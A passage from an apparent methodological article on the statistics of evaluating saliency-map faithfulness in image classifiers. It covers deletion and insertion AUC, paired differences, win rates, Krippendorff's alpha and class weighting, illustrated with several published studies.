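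A smaller standard deviation is a real advantage in one situation, when two methods have nearly equal means on the same images and the same measure, as RISE and LRP do on CIFAR-10. The method with less spread may then be the safer choice for somebody who has to rely on every map. But the advantage is having fewer very bad maps, and a quantile from the bad end measures that directly, whereas unusually good maps raise the standard deviation as much as unusually bad ones do.

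### The wafer-inspection study

In their May 2026 study, Jia and colleagues supplement the mean and standard deviation with effect sizes, bootstrap intervals, and results for each class and for each training run. Their data come from WM-811K, a public collection of maps that mark each chip on a silicon wafer as working or defective. About 173,000 of the maps are labeled with one of eight defect patterns or "None".

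They trained four types of network three times each and paired each type with a saliency method that suits its structure. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers. They used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, which is also a transformer, and for the convolutional networks DenseNet121 and ResNet18+CBAM, because all three keep a grid of image positions up to the last stage.

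For each trained network they took 22 wafers from each of the nine classes, or 198 per run and 594 per type. They removed pixels in 20 steps until none were left, setting each removed pixel to zero, the value of the background outside the wafer. As they did this, they tracked the probability of the predicted class.

| Network and method | Deletion AUC: mean (standard deviation) | 95% bootstrap interval | Means of the three runs | Random ordering, one run |
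|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 (0.233) | 0.192–0.231 | 0.188, 0.221, 0.223 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 (0.233) | 0.413–0.450 | 0.413, 0.440, 0.444 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 (0.270) | 0.474–0.515 | 0.485, 0.486, 0.512 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 (0.286) | 0.503–0.548 | 0.514, 0.519, 0.544 | 0.508 |

ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny have the same standard deviation, although one mean is twice the other. Each row pairs a network with a method, so the rows alone don't show that attention rollout is better than Grad-CAM. A separate test supports that conclusion for ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to one of the ViT-Tiny networks and got a deletion AUC of 0.492, against 0.221 for attention rollout.

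The paper measures effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Between ViT-Tiny and ResNet18+CBAM, d is (0.211 − 0.495)/0.252 = −1.13, which is large by the usual convention. It is −1.21 against DenseNet121 and about −0.95 against Swin-Tiny, though the abstract gives the size as above 1.1 for all three. Unlike a standard error, d doesn't change systematically with the number of images. But its unit is the standard deviation across images, which reflects both the method and the difficulty of the images. The same difference between the means would give a smaller d on a more varied set of wafers.

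To estimate a 95% bootstrap interval, they drew 594 scores at random from the 594 they had, allowing repeats, and computed the mean. They repeated this 2,000 times. The interval is almost identical to the one from the simple formula, which for ViT-Tiny is 0.211 ± 1.96 × 0.233/√594, or 0.192 to 0.230. The bootstrap is more useful for a median, which has no such simple formula.

Jia and colleagues warn that these intervals describe only the uncertainty from sampling wafers, because all 594 scores come from three trained networks. Treating the three run means as the data gives much wider 95% intervals, based on the t distribution: 0.16 to 0.26 for ViT-Tiny, 0.39 to 0.47 for Swin-Tiny and 0.46 to 0.53 for ResNet18+CBAM. ViT-Tiny is still clearly ahead, but the gap between Swin-Tiny and ResNet18+CBAM is less certain than the bootstrap intervals suggest.

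Three runs are very few for estimating variation between runs. Swin-Tiny's first run with one of the planned random seeds failed to learn the task, reaching a balanced accuracy of 23.4%, so the researchers replaced it with a run from another seed. The ± 0.017 for Swin-Tiny therefore describes variation among successful runs. In one set of runs, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121 differ by only 0.002, although the researchers call the order of the four networks unambiguous at every seed.

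Much of the large standard deviation across images comes from differences between classes. ViT-Tiny's mean deletion AUC is 0.073 for defects in the centre of the wafer, 0.094 for rings at the edge and 0.593 for wafers without a defect. The last figure is probably high because blanking chips on a defect-free wafer removes no defect, so the network keeps predicting "None". Differences between the nine class means account for about a third of the variance across images for Swin-Tiny, about half for ViT-Tiny and ResNet18+CBAM, and nearly three-fifths for DenseNet121.

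ViT-Tiny has the lowest deletion AUC in eight of the nine classes. The exception is "Near-Full", where defects cover almost the whole wafer and all four networks score between 0.15 and 0.20. Jia and colleagues argue that such consistency is hard to attribute to noise. That is reasonable for most classes, but for "None" ViT-Tiny scores only slightly lower than Swin-Tiny (0.593 versus 0.609), with 66 wafers per network.

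"None" makes up one-ninth of the test set but about 85% of the labelled wafers. If the test set had that larger share, with the rest spread evenly over the defect classes, ViT-Tiny's mean would be about 0.53 and Swin-Tiny's about 0.58. The gap between them would shrink from 0.22 to 0.05 with the same maps. If an inspector needs maps mainly for defective wafers, the means without "None" are more relevant: 0.163 for ViT-Tiny, 0.410 for Swin-Tiny, 0.466 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.482 for DenseNet121.

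The comparison with random pixel ordering was the least favorable to Grad-CAM. On ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 in the run used for this comparison, against 0.498 for random ordering. On DenseNet121 it scored 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for random ordering. The first two columns of numbers do not show this. A narrow interval around 0.5 shows that the experiment measured the score precisely, but not that the maps identified important pixels.

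The replacement value made the largest difference. Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on one run per network, blurring the pixels instead of setting them to zero. ViT-Tiny's deletion AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18+CBAM ranked first with 0.559. They suggest that blurring leaves part of a compact defect visible, which penalises a map that marks the defect precisely. ViT-Tiny's original interval, 0.192 to 0.231, did not account for this change because every score used to calculate it came from setting pixels to zero.

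## Testing whether one method beats another on the same images

Researchers normally test all the saliency methods in a paper on the same photographs, so any two methods can be compared photograph by photograph. Suppose that method A scores 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 on three photographs and method B scores 0.85, 0.45 and 0.05. Both standard deviations are 0.40, and the ranges within one standard deviation of each mean overlap almost completely, but A scores 0.05 higher on every photograph. Overlapping ranges don't show that two methods are equal, because the overlap may only mean that some photographs are easy for both methods and others are hard for both.

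### The paired difference

The paired difference on image i is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, one method's score minus the other's. Its mean equals the gap between the two methods' means. Its variance is

s²(A − B) = s²(A) + s²(B) − 2r · s(A) · s(B),

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across images. If both methods tend to do well on the same images, r is positive and the last term removes the variation they share. Dividing s(A − B) by √n gives the standard error of the mean difference.

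*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing language models that answer the same questions, and the mathematics is identical. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated gap by the fraction r. In an example with r = 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general, because it makes the comparison more sensitive without new data.

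For example, two methods might have mean insertion scores of 0.50 and 0.34 on 100 images, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.25. These values are in the range that Bodria and colleagues report for ImageNet. The difference between the means, 0.16, is smaller than either standard deviation. The table shows how the comparison depends on r. The last column assumes that the paired differences are normally distributed.

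| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Images on which the better method loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.51 | 0.051 | 3.1 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 7.0 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 14 | 8% |

The assumed correlation of 0.6 is plausible, since Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 between saliency methods for AOPC under MoRF on CIFAR-10. The correlations could be different for insertion scores on ImageNet.

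Even the worst possible correlation, −1, leaves a gap of more than three standard errors. In this case the published means and standard deviations are enough to conclude that the gap is not an accident of which 100 images the researchers picked, but not to work out how often the better method beats the other on an individual image.

### Win rates

The win rate depends on how the differences are distributed across images, as well as on r. The means and standard deviations in the example would also fit a method that wins by 0.70 on 30 images and loses by 0.07 on the other 70. Its mean lead would still be 0.16, but it would have the worse score on most images.

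In the imaginary test on 1,000 photographs, LRP had a mean score of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.23) and integrated gradients had 0.41 (0.22). If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the difference between them on each photograph has a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.0064, so LRP's lead is 4.7 standard errors. If the differences follow a bell curve, LRP would score higher on only about 56% of the photographs. The lead would be real, but small compared with the variation from one photograph to the next.

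Gevaert and colleagues report win rates for DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference image. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, which takes more computation. The two methods had very similar scores overall, but on ImageNet DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images under most measures. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images, so a developer working with similar images would gain nothing from the extra computation.

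A high win rate can also hide serious failures. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) gives an example with 40 datasets, and the same reasoning applies to 40 images. Method A scores 0.81 to method B's 0.80 on 30 of the datasets, and 0.10 to B's 0.95 on the other 10. A has a win rate of 75%, but its mean is 0.63, against 0.84 for B.

One proposal is to multiply each method's rank by a weight that grows as its score approaches the worst score on that dataset. The weights depend on which other methods are compared. On the 30 datasets where B scores 0.80, its weighted rank is about 2.03 if a third method scores 0.20, but 4 if the third method scores 0.79. For two saliency methods, printing the mean difference beside the win rate gives the same warning more directly.

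Many tables still omit both. *GRAPE* (2026), for example, compares two systems for diagnosing tuberculosis, GRAPE and CSR, on 200 images. It gives the mean and standard deviation of deletion and insertion AUC and prints the better mean in bold. CSR's deletion AUC is 0.923 ± 0.104, and GRAPE's mean is 0.031 worse.

Miller suggests a table with one row per comparison that gives the mean difference, its standard error, a 95% confidence interval and the correlation. Adding the win rate would take one more column. The researchers already have the per-image scores, so none of this requires rerunning the classifier.

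### Bootstrap and rank tests

A bootstrap for paired data has to keep both methods' scores for each image together, because drawing each method's scores separately would lose the correlation between them. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer.

Neither the usual formula nor the bootstrap is safe with very few images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 15 questions from a mathematics contest, where both produced some error bars of zero width. Similarly, if one saliency method won on all 15 images in a test, both would give an interval for the win rate from 100% to 100%, while an exact 95% interval runs from 78% to 100%. With 76 wins on 100 images, the usual formula gives a reasonable interval of 68% to 84%.

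The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does not require the paired differences to follow a bell curve. It ranks the differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and checks whether the two sums differ by more than chance would explain. Gevaert and colleagues used it to compare methods with random maps and with each other.

A rank test does not test the mean difference, so the two can favour different methods. Suppose the first method's score minus the second's is +0.01, +0.02, +0.03, +0.04 and −0.40 on five images. The first method wins on four of the five, and the positive ranks add up to 10 against 5 for the negative one, so both the number of wins and the rank sums favour it. But the mean difference is −0.06, which favours the second method. Five images are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same disagreement can occur with thousands.

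All these calculations assume that the images are independent. Several frames from one video, or several crops of one photograph, contain less information than the same number of unrelated images. Miller corrects the standard error by treating related items as a cluster. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

### Many comparisons and large samples

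A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equal. Researchers often call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so if all thirteen were equally good, about four pairs would still fall below 0.05 by chance.

Holm's procedure corrects for testing many pairs of methods. With 13 methods there are 78 pairs, so it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/78, the next with 0.05/77, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 13 methods for explaining models that process documents. The paper first used a Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and then Wilcoxon tests on the pairs. Many methods with clearly different average ranks were statistically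 indistinguishable.

Their data points were the mean scores for each combination of dataset and model, not the scores of individual documents. Eight datasets and four models give at most 32 means. A test on these means checks whether a method's lead carries over to other datasets and models, which is harder to establish than a lead on more images of the same kind. With so few data points, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

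With a large sample, even a very small lead can be statistically significant. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, a lead of 0.004 is two standard errors with 10,000 images, although the leading method would score higher on only about 51% of them. Changing the replacement value can move a score by far more than 0.004.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), which studies how the choice of threshold affects evaluation in medical imaging, made 133 comparisons. All were significant after Holm's correction, with corrected p-values from 1.3 × 10⁻⁸⁰ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. These p-values show that the differences were not due to chance, but the effect sizes, which ranged from 7% to 41% at low thresholds, are more useful for deciding whether the differences matter.

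### Tomsett's experiment on 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues examined whether removal tests give consistent results. They trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class. They compared four saliency methods: the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. As a control, they added a Sobel edge detector, which marks sharp changes in the picture without using the network but produces maps much like those of some saliency methods.

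They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, in MoRF and LeRF order. They ran each test twice, once replacing the removed pixels with the dataset mean and once with random colours. As a random baseline, they averaged the AOPCs of 100 random orders on each image. They also computed the correlation, across 100 randomly chosen pixels, between a pixel's value in the map and the drop in score when only that pixel is replaced.

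Because there were so many images, the 95% confidence intervals for the mean AOPCs were barely visible on the plots. Scores varied widely between individual images, but earlier papers reported only means, which hid this variation.

The ranking of the methods depended on the test. Under MoRF, gradient times input came first when the dataset mean replaced the pixels, and DeepSHAP came first when random colours did. The gradient and deep Taylor decomposition tied when the mean colour replaced the pixels, but the gradient was better with random colours. Under LeRF, the ranking was the same for both replacements but roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP was third and gradient times input was last.

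Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing such an area with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses. Both methods do worse under MoRF because replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast without removing the edge. Random colours break up the edge more thoroughly, and both methods scored better under MoRF with random colours.

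The second reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP can give pixels negative values, marking them as evidence against the class, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise its score, but the network already gave a probability above 0.99 to 59% of the images, so the score could hardly rise. Under LeRF, both methods did worse than random ordering, but they did better than it on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

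These explanations fit the results well, and the comparison by confidence is direct evidence for the second. They also show why the LeRF ranking is a poor guide to faithfulness in this experiment, where a map that ignores the network did at least as well as maps computed from it.

### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues then asked whether different images rank the methods in the same order. They borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far several raters agree. Here each image acts as a rater that ranks the saliency methods by their scores. The formula is

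α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

| Measure | Mean colour, with edge detection | Random colours, with edge detection | Mean colour, without edge detection | Random colours, without edge detection |
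|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC under MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC under MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC under LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC under LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation over single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

For MoRF, alpha ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value in the experiment was well below that. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores do not reliably indicate how faithful each method will be on future images.

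They also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods' scores rank the images. Excluding edge detection, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC under MoRF, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel measure. Pairing scores by image therefore makes AOPC comparisons much more precise, but helps less with the single-pixel measure.

Finally, they correlated different measures of the same method's maps. The correlation between AOPC with random colours and AOPC with the mean colour, both under MoRF, ranged from 0.57 for edge detection to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. The correlation between the single-pixel measure and AOPC under MoRF was lower, from 0.00 to 0.34. They take the generally low and variable correlations as a sign that the measures do not all capture the same property.

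The AOPCs under MoRF and LeRF were positively correlated across images for all five kinds of map, from 0.11 for edge detection to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. If both tests measured faithfulness, the correlation should be negative, because a faithful map should have a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF. Images that lost a lot of score without their top-ranked pixels also tended to lose a lot without their bottom-ranked ones. A per-image AOPC therefore seems to depend partly on how easily the network's score for that image drops, whatever the map.

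Frog images had better AOPCs than images of other classes under MoRF and worse ones under LeRF. This would happen if the network's confidence in frogs fell easily in either order. Tomsett and colleagues do not establish what caused the class differences. Subtracting one method's score from another's on the same image removes much of this variation, because both scores depend on the same network and image.

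### How much a low alpha matters

With only two methods, alpha follows from the win rate. If A beats B on a share p of the images, two images picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ by chance. For a large number of images, this gives

α = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

Alpha can be low even when the means clearly differ. In the insertion example with a correlation of 0.6, the gap between the means is 7 standard errors, but alpha is only 0.27 because the better method wins on 76% of the images. Alpha would reach 0.65 only if a method won on 90% of them.

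The same holds for more than two methods. If there are no ties, alpha is almost identical to Kendall's W, and multiplying W by n(k − 1), for n images and k methods, gives the Friedman statistic. The lowest alpha for MoRF, 0.07, came from four methods on 10,000 images. This gives a Friedman statistic of about 2,100, well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Even in this test, the methods' average ranks differed by far more than chance would explain.

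Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right for someone who has one new image and wants to know which map to trust, because a method that leads on average may well do worse on that image. The average can still be a good basis for choosing a method to use on thousands of similar images. For that choice, the changes in ranking between replacement values and between MoRF and LeRF are more serious, because testing more images cannot remove them.

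Near-ties also lower alpha. If A beats B on every image, alpha is 1. Adding a method C that is practically a copy of B, so that B and C take second place equally often, lowers alpha to 0.75. The test still ranks A first on every image, and only the order of B and C varies, which hardly matters. In Tomsett's table, by contrast, including edge detection raised alpha for 100 pixels under MoRF from 0.37 to 0.48 because the edge detector nearly always ranked low, even though the test was no better at separating the four real methods. Alpha uses only ranks, so it can't show whether the disagreements between images involve gaps of 0.001 or 0.5, but a plot of the paired differences can.

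Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task. They describe the experiment as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable, and don't claim that they generally are. They advise researchers to run the same checks on their own model and data, and to use several measures.

### Later results with the same checks

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 saliency methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most alphas were again fairly low, with the highest values mainly on MNIST and a similar dataset of small clothing images. They conclude that researchers should use statistical tests before making claims about a whole dataset. This is a more moderate interpretation of low alpha than Tomsett and colleagues give.

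Unlike Tomsett and colleagues, they found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of a measure, so they suggest computing only one. As they define the areas, a good map has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area, so a negative correlation means that the two versions agree. Their result may differ because they recorded logits, which are not capped at 1, so highly confident predictions would distort LeRF less.

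They also regard different replacement values as largely redundant. On ImageNet, deletion scores with the mean colour and with random values had a correlation of 0.85 under MoRF. But they computed these correlations across images for each method separately and then averaged them. Adding 0.1 to every score of one method would leave its correlation unchanged but could move it from last place to first. Such high correlations are therefore compatible with the ranking changes that Tomsett and colleagues, and later Picard and colleagues, observed. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise reports that most tests without retraining, as well as ROAR, rank methods inconsistently under MoRF and LeRF.

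Alpha also depends on how the network was trained. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, compared 12 saliency methods on five datasets, using 100 to 200 images from each. They retrained a ResNet-50 on partly masked images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. On bird photographs, RISE had the best deletion score of four methods on about 60% of images before retraining and over 80% after. On car photographs, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one measure but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

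A more consistent ranking can reduce the number of images a comparison needs. Gomez and Mouchère estimated what share of their images was needed to keep the same method in first place with 95% probability. For Grad-CAM and three similar methods, the average share fell from 47% to 29% after retraining. For the group that includes RISE, it rose from 70% to 76%. As with ROAR, the results may not apply to a classifier already in use.

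The significance tests are unsound. Each one uses a t-test or a rank test to compare 5,000 bootstrap values of alpha for one network with 5,000 for the other. The spread of these values already represents the uncertainty in alpha. Treating them as independent observations makes almost any difference significant, and drawing more bootstrap samples would make even smaller differences significant. A sound test would use the same images for both networks in each bootstrap sample, calculate the difference between the two alphas, and check whether the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero.

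Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found much higher values of alpha with a test that removes no pixels. They arranged two photographs of the target class and two of other classes in a two-by-two mosaic and checked where each map's positive and negative values fell. One of their measures, precision, is the share of the positive values that falls on the two target photographs.

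With eight saliency methods and a ResNet50, alpha for precision was 0.71 on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. It was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars but 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. With VGG11, an older and smaller network, alpha on the same three sets was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. For the four methods that also produce negative values, alpha on ImageNet with ResNet50 ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across seven measures. Two of the seven are each one minus another of the measures, so they add no independent evidence.

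A high alpha doesn't prove a measure is valid, as Fresz and colleagues acknowledge. On the mountain dogs, alpha was 0.24 for precision but 0.98 for sensitivity, the positive share of all the values on the target photographs. One of the four methods, B-cos, produces hardly any negative values, so its sensitivity is close to 1 whichever dog it marks. The near-perfect agreement probably reflects fixed tendencies like this in the methods, since the network could barely tell the two breeds apart.

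Fresz and colleagues found that correlations between methods were mostly below 0.8. On the cats and cars, most were close to zero and none reached 0.6. One method's poor score on a mosaic would therefore barely help predict another's, and pairing would reduce the standard error very little. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet based on the two properties they tested, but no method did well on every measure, and they advise against choosing a method based on a single measure.

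## What the average area leaves out

Win rates and paired differences show how a method's lead varies from image to image, but both use only a single area per image for each method. Curves with different shapes can have the same area, and maps that look nothing alike can produce curves with the same area. The average over images also depends on how many images of each class the test set contains. The standard deviation is calculated from the same per-image areas, so it does not directly reveal any of these differences.

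### One area, two shapes

Suppose that when regions are removed in one map's order, the first removal lowers the score by 0.6 and later removals have no further effect. The drops from the intact image are then 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a curve we call the step. Another map of the same image gives drops of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which we call the ramp. The table gives each curve's average drop if the run stops after one, two, three or four removals.

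| Stop after | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 removal | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 removals | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 removals | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 removals | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The curves cross between the second and third removals. The step still has the larger area after three removals because its early lead counts towards every later average. If the run continued and the ramp kept its larger drops, the ramp would have the larger area. Even the tie at four removals depends on how the area is computed, since the trapezoidal rule gives 0.525 for the step and 0.488 for the ramp.

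If every image in a test set produced these two curves, both methods would have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0. The table would not show that one map began with a single decisive region, followed by three that added nothing, while every region in the other map added new evidence. The step curve's map would be better for a doctor who looks only at the brightest spot on a scan, but someone checking whether a classifier also relies on the background would need the ramp curve's map.

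Any such area is a weighted sum of the drops,

score = Σ_k w_k d_k,

where d_k is the drop at step k and the weights w_k add up to 1. Stopping at step L gives the first L drops a weight of 1/L each and the later ones no weight. If one method's drop is at least as large as another's at every step, no set of weights can put it behind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly treats a method as sounder if its curve runs below all the others. If the curves cross, some weights favour one method and some the other, and equal weights are only one choice.

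A method's curve can also cross the curve for random ordering. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, most methods did worse than random erasing once enough pixels were gone. The book attributes this to the fact that replacing pixels with grey or black is a poor way to destroy information. Whether such a method beats random ordering on area may depend on how many pixels the experimenter erases.

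Reporting the area at several stopping points, such as 10%, 30% and 100% of the image, would reveal a change in ranking like the one in the table. The experimenter should fix those points before seeing the results, because when the curves cross, the choice of stopping point can determine which method scores better.

### A fast start and a stall

Integrated gradients can behave like the step. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compared it with LRP and with occlusion of 32-by-32-pixel patches. They tested the methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and filled the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. All three methods did much better than random ordering. The score fell by far the fastest at first with integrated gradients, but then levelled off. With occlusion and LRP, it kept falling until no evidence for the class was left.

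Their explanation is that integrated gradients picks the pixels the network is most sensitive to but doesn't find the whole pattern the network recognises. They show a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog that had lost most of its score after 10% of the removals but still looked almost intact. They argue that removing pixels in the ranked order had, in effect, produced an adversarial example.

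The dog's intact appearance to a person is weak evidence of which pixels the network was using. The stall is better evidence, because a score that stops falling suggests that the lower-ranked pixels still support the class. Four of the review's five authors had also helped to develop LRP, but anyone can check the shape of the curve. The area combines the fast start and the stall into one number, so a reader who sees only that number can't detect either.

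Ancona and colleagues had found the opposite order on their image of a handwritten zero, with occlusion ahead at first and integrated gradients ahead later. But their occlusion measured the effect of each pixel alone, whereas a patch of 32 by 32 pixels measures the joint effect of about a thousand pixels. A method's early lead therefore depends partly on its settings, such as patch size.

Perturbation curves can cross more than once. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained one network to mask the unneeded parts of a picture and a ResNet-18 to classify what remained. They used the masks as saliency maps and compared them with occlusion maps of the same classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs. They removed or restored the pixels in 50 steps, using noise matched to each photograph in place of missing pixels.

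Formby and colleagues conclude that the masks did better than occlusion on both tests, because they had a better deletion AUC (0.160 against 0.187) and a barely better insertion AUC (0.575 against 0.572). In their plot, however, occlusion was ahead on both tests for roughly the first 20% of the pixels. On insertion, the masks then led until about 60%, when occlusion overtook them again. Somebody who looks only at the top tenth of a map would therefore do better with occlusion.

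They also saw in the plot that the insertion curve for the masks levelled off at about half of the pixels and then rose again over the last fifth. Looking at individual photographs, they found this late rise mostly where the classifier was wrong. They suspect that the last pixels complete the outlines between objects and background.

A plotted mean curve can also hide how the score changes on individual images. Suppose the score collapses from 1 to 0 after 10% of the pixels on half of the images and after 90% on the other half. The mean curve is flat at 0.5 between those two points, although no image ever had a score of 0.5. The areas under the individual curves are 0.1 and 0.9, and their standard deviation of 0.4 hints at this difference. Plotting the quartiles of the score at each step, or a sample of single curves, would show the two groups.

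### A tie on breast scans

In one medical study, two saliency methods tie on one area and swap ranks on others. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a classifier on 792 of the scans and tested it on 116. The classifier extracts features from each slice of a scan with a vision transformer, then combines them with a second transformer. It was right on only 57% of the test scans, but a saliency map can be faithful to a wrong decision.

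They tested seven saliency methods. Five produce a different map for each class: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three that combine attention weights with gradients, including Gradient Attention Rollout. They removed patches in steps of 5% and tried four ways of removing them. Two replaced the patch with extreme values outside the range of the real scans, called black and white, and a third used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, withheld the patch from the transformer. The table gives some of the deletion AUCs, where lower is better.

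| Replacement | Random ordering | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the choice of replacement changed the methods' lead over random ordering much more than it changed their ranking. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every replacement, never more than 0.010 apart, and HiResCAM always came last of the five class-specific methods. With black patches, the best method beat random ordering by only 0.009 and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random, while with attention masking the best methods led by 0.176. The paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement is therefore broader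 than its results support.

They prefer attention masking because it fully removes a patch and separates the methods better. Better separation is useful, but it does not show that the resulting ranking is correct. The deletion AUC of a method called GMAR under attention masking also needs checking, because it is 0.412 in one of their tables and about 0.446 in another.

With attention masking, the two leading methods had the same average area to three decimal places, but they differ on other summaries of the same test. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

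| Summary | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, all steps (lower is better) | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
| Deletion, first 30% (lower is better) | 0.110 (0.103–0.118) | 0.117 (0.108–0.127) |
| Insertion, all steps (higher is better) | 0.621 (0.591–0.652) | 0.637 (0.605–0.669) |
| Insertion, first 30% (higher is better) | 0.167 (0.158–0.177) | 0.172 (0.160–0.183) |

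Subtracting the area for the first 30% of the removals from the full area leaves 0.226 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.219 for Grad-CAM. Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.007 over the first 30% and trailed by the same amount over the remaining 70%, so the two methods tied at 0.336 overall.

Those differences may be due to chance in which 116 scans were tested. The intervals overlap in every row, and nobody has published the paired differences, which would allow a more sensitive test. Which method ranks higher depends on the summary used, but the study doesn't prove that either is better early in the run or on insertion.

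The tie also ends when the maps carry no information about the class. Plain attention methods give the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. The deletion AUC rose from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout and from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM. Attention rollout without gradients scored 0.413. They infer that part of the original advantage came from class information. But the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones, so averaging may not explain the whole change.

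### The mix of images

For all these results, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the scores within each class and then averaged the three class means, so each diagnosis counts for a third however many scans it has. Most papers average over all images, so classes with more test images count for more.

That choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A has an AOPC of 0.7 on huskies and 0.3 on wolves, while method B has 0.5 and 0.4.

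| | Huskies | Wolves | Mean with 50% huskies | Mean with 20% huskies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Method A has the larger average area when half the photographs show huskies and half show wolves, but method B does when four-fifths show wolves, even though each method's maps are the same in both cases. The averages are equal when one-third of the photographs show huskies.

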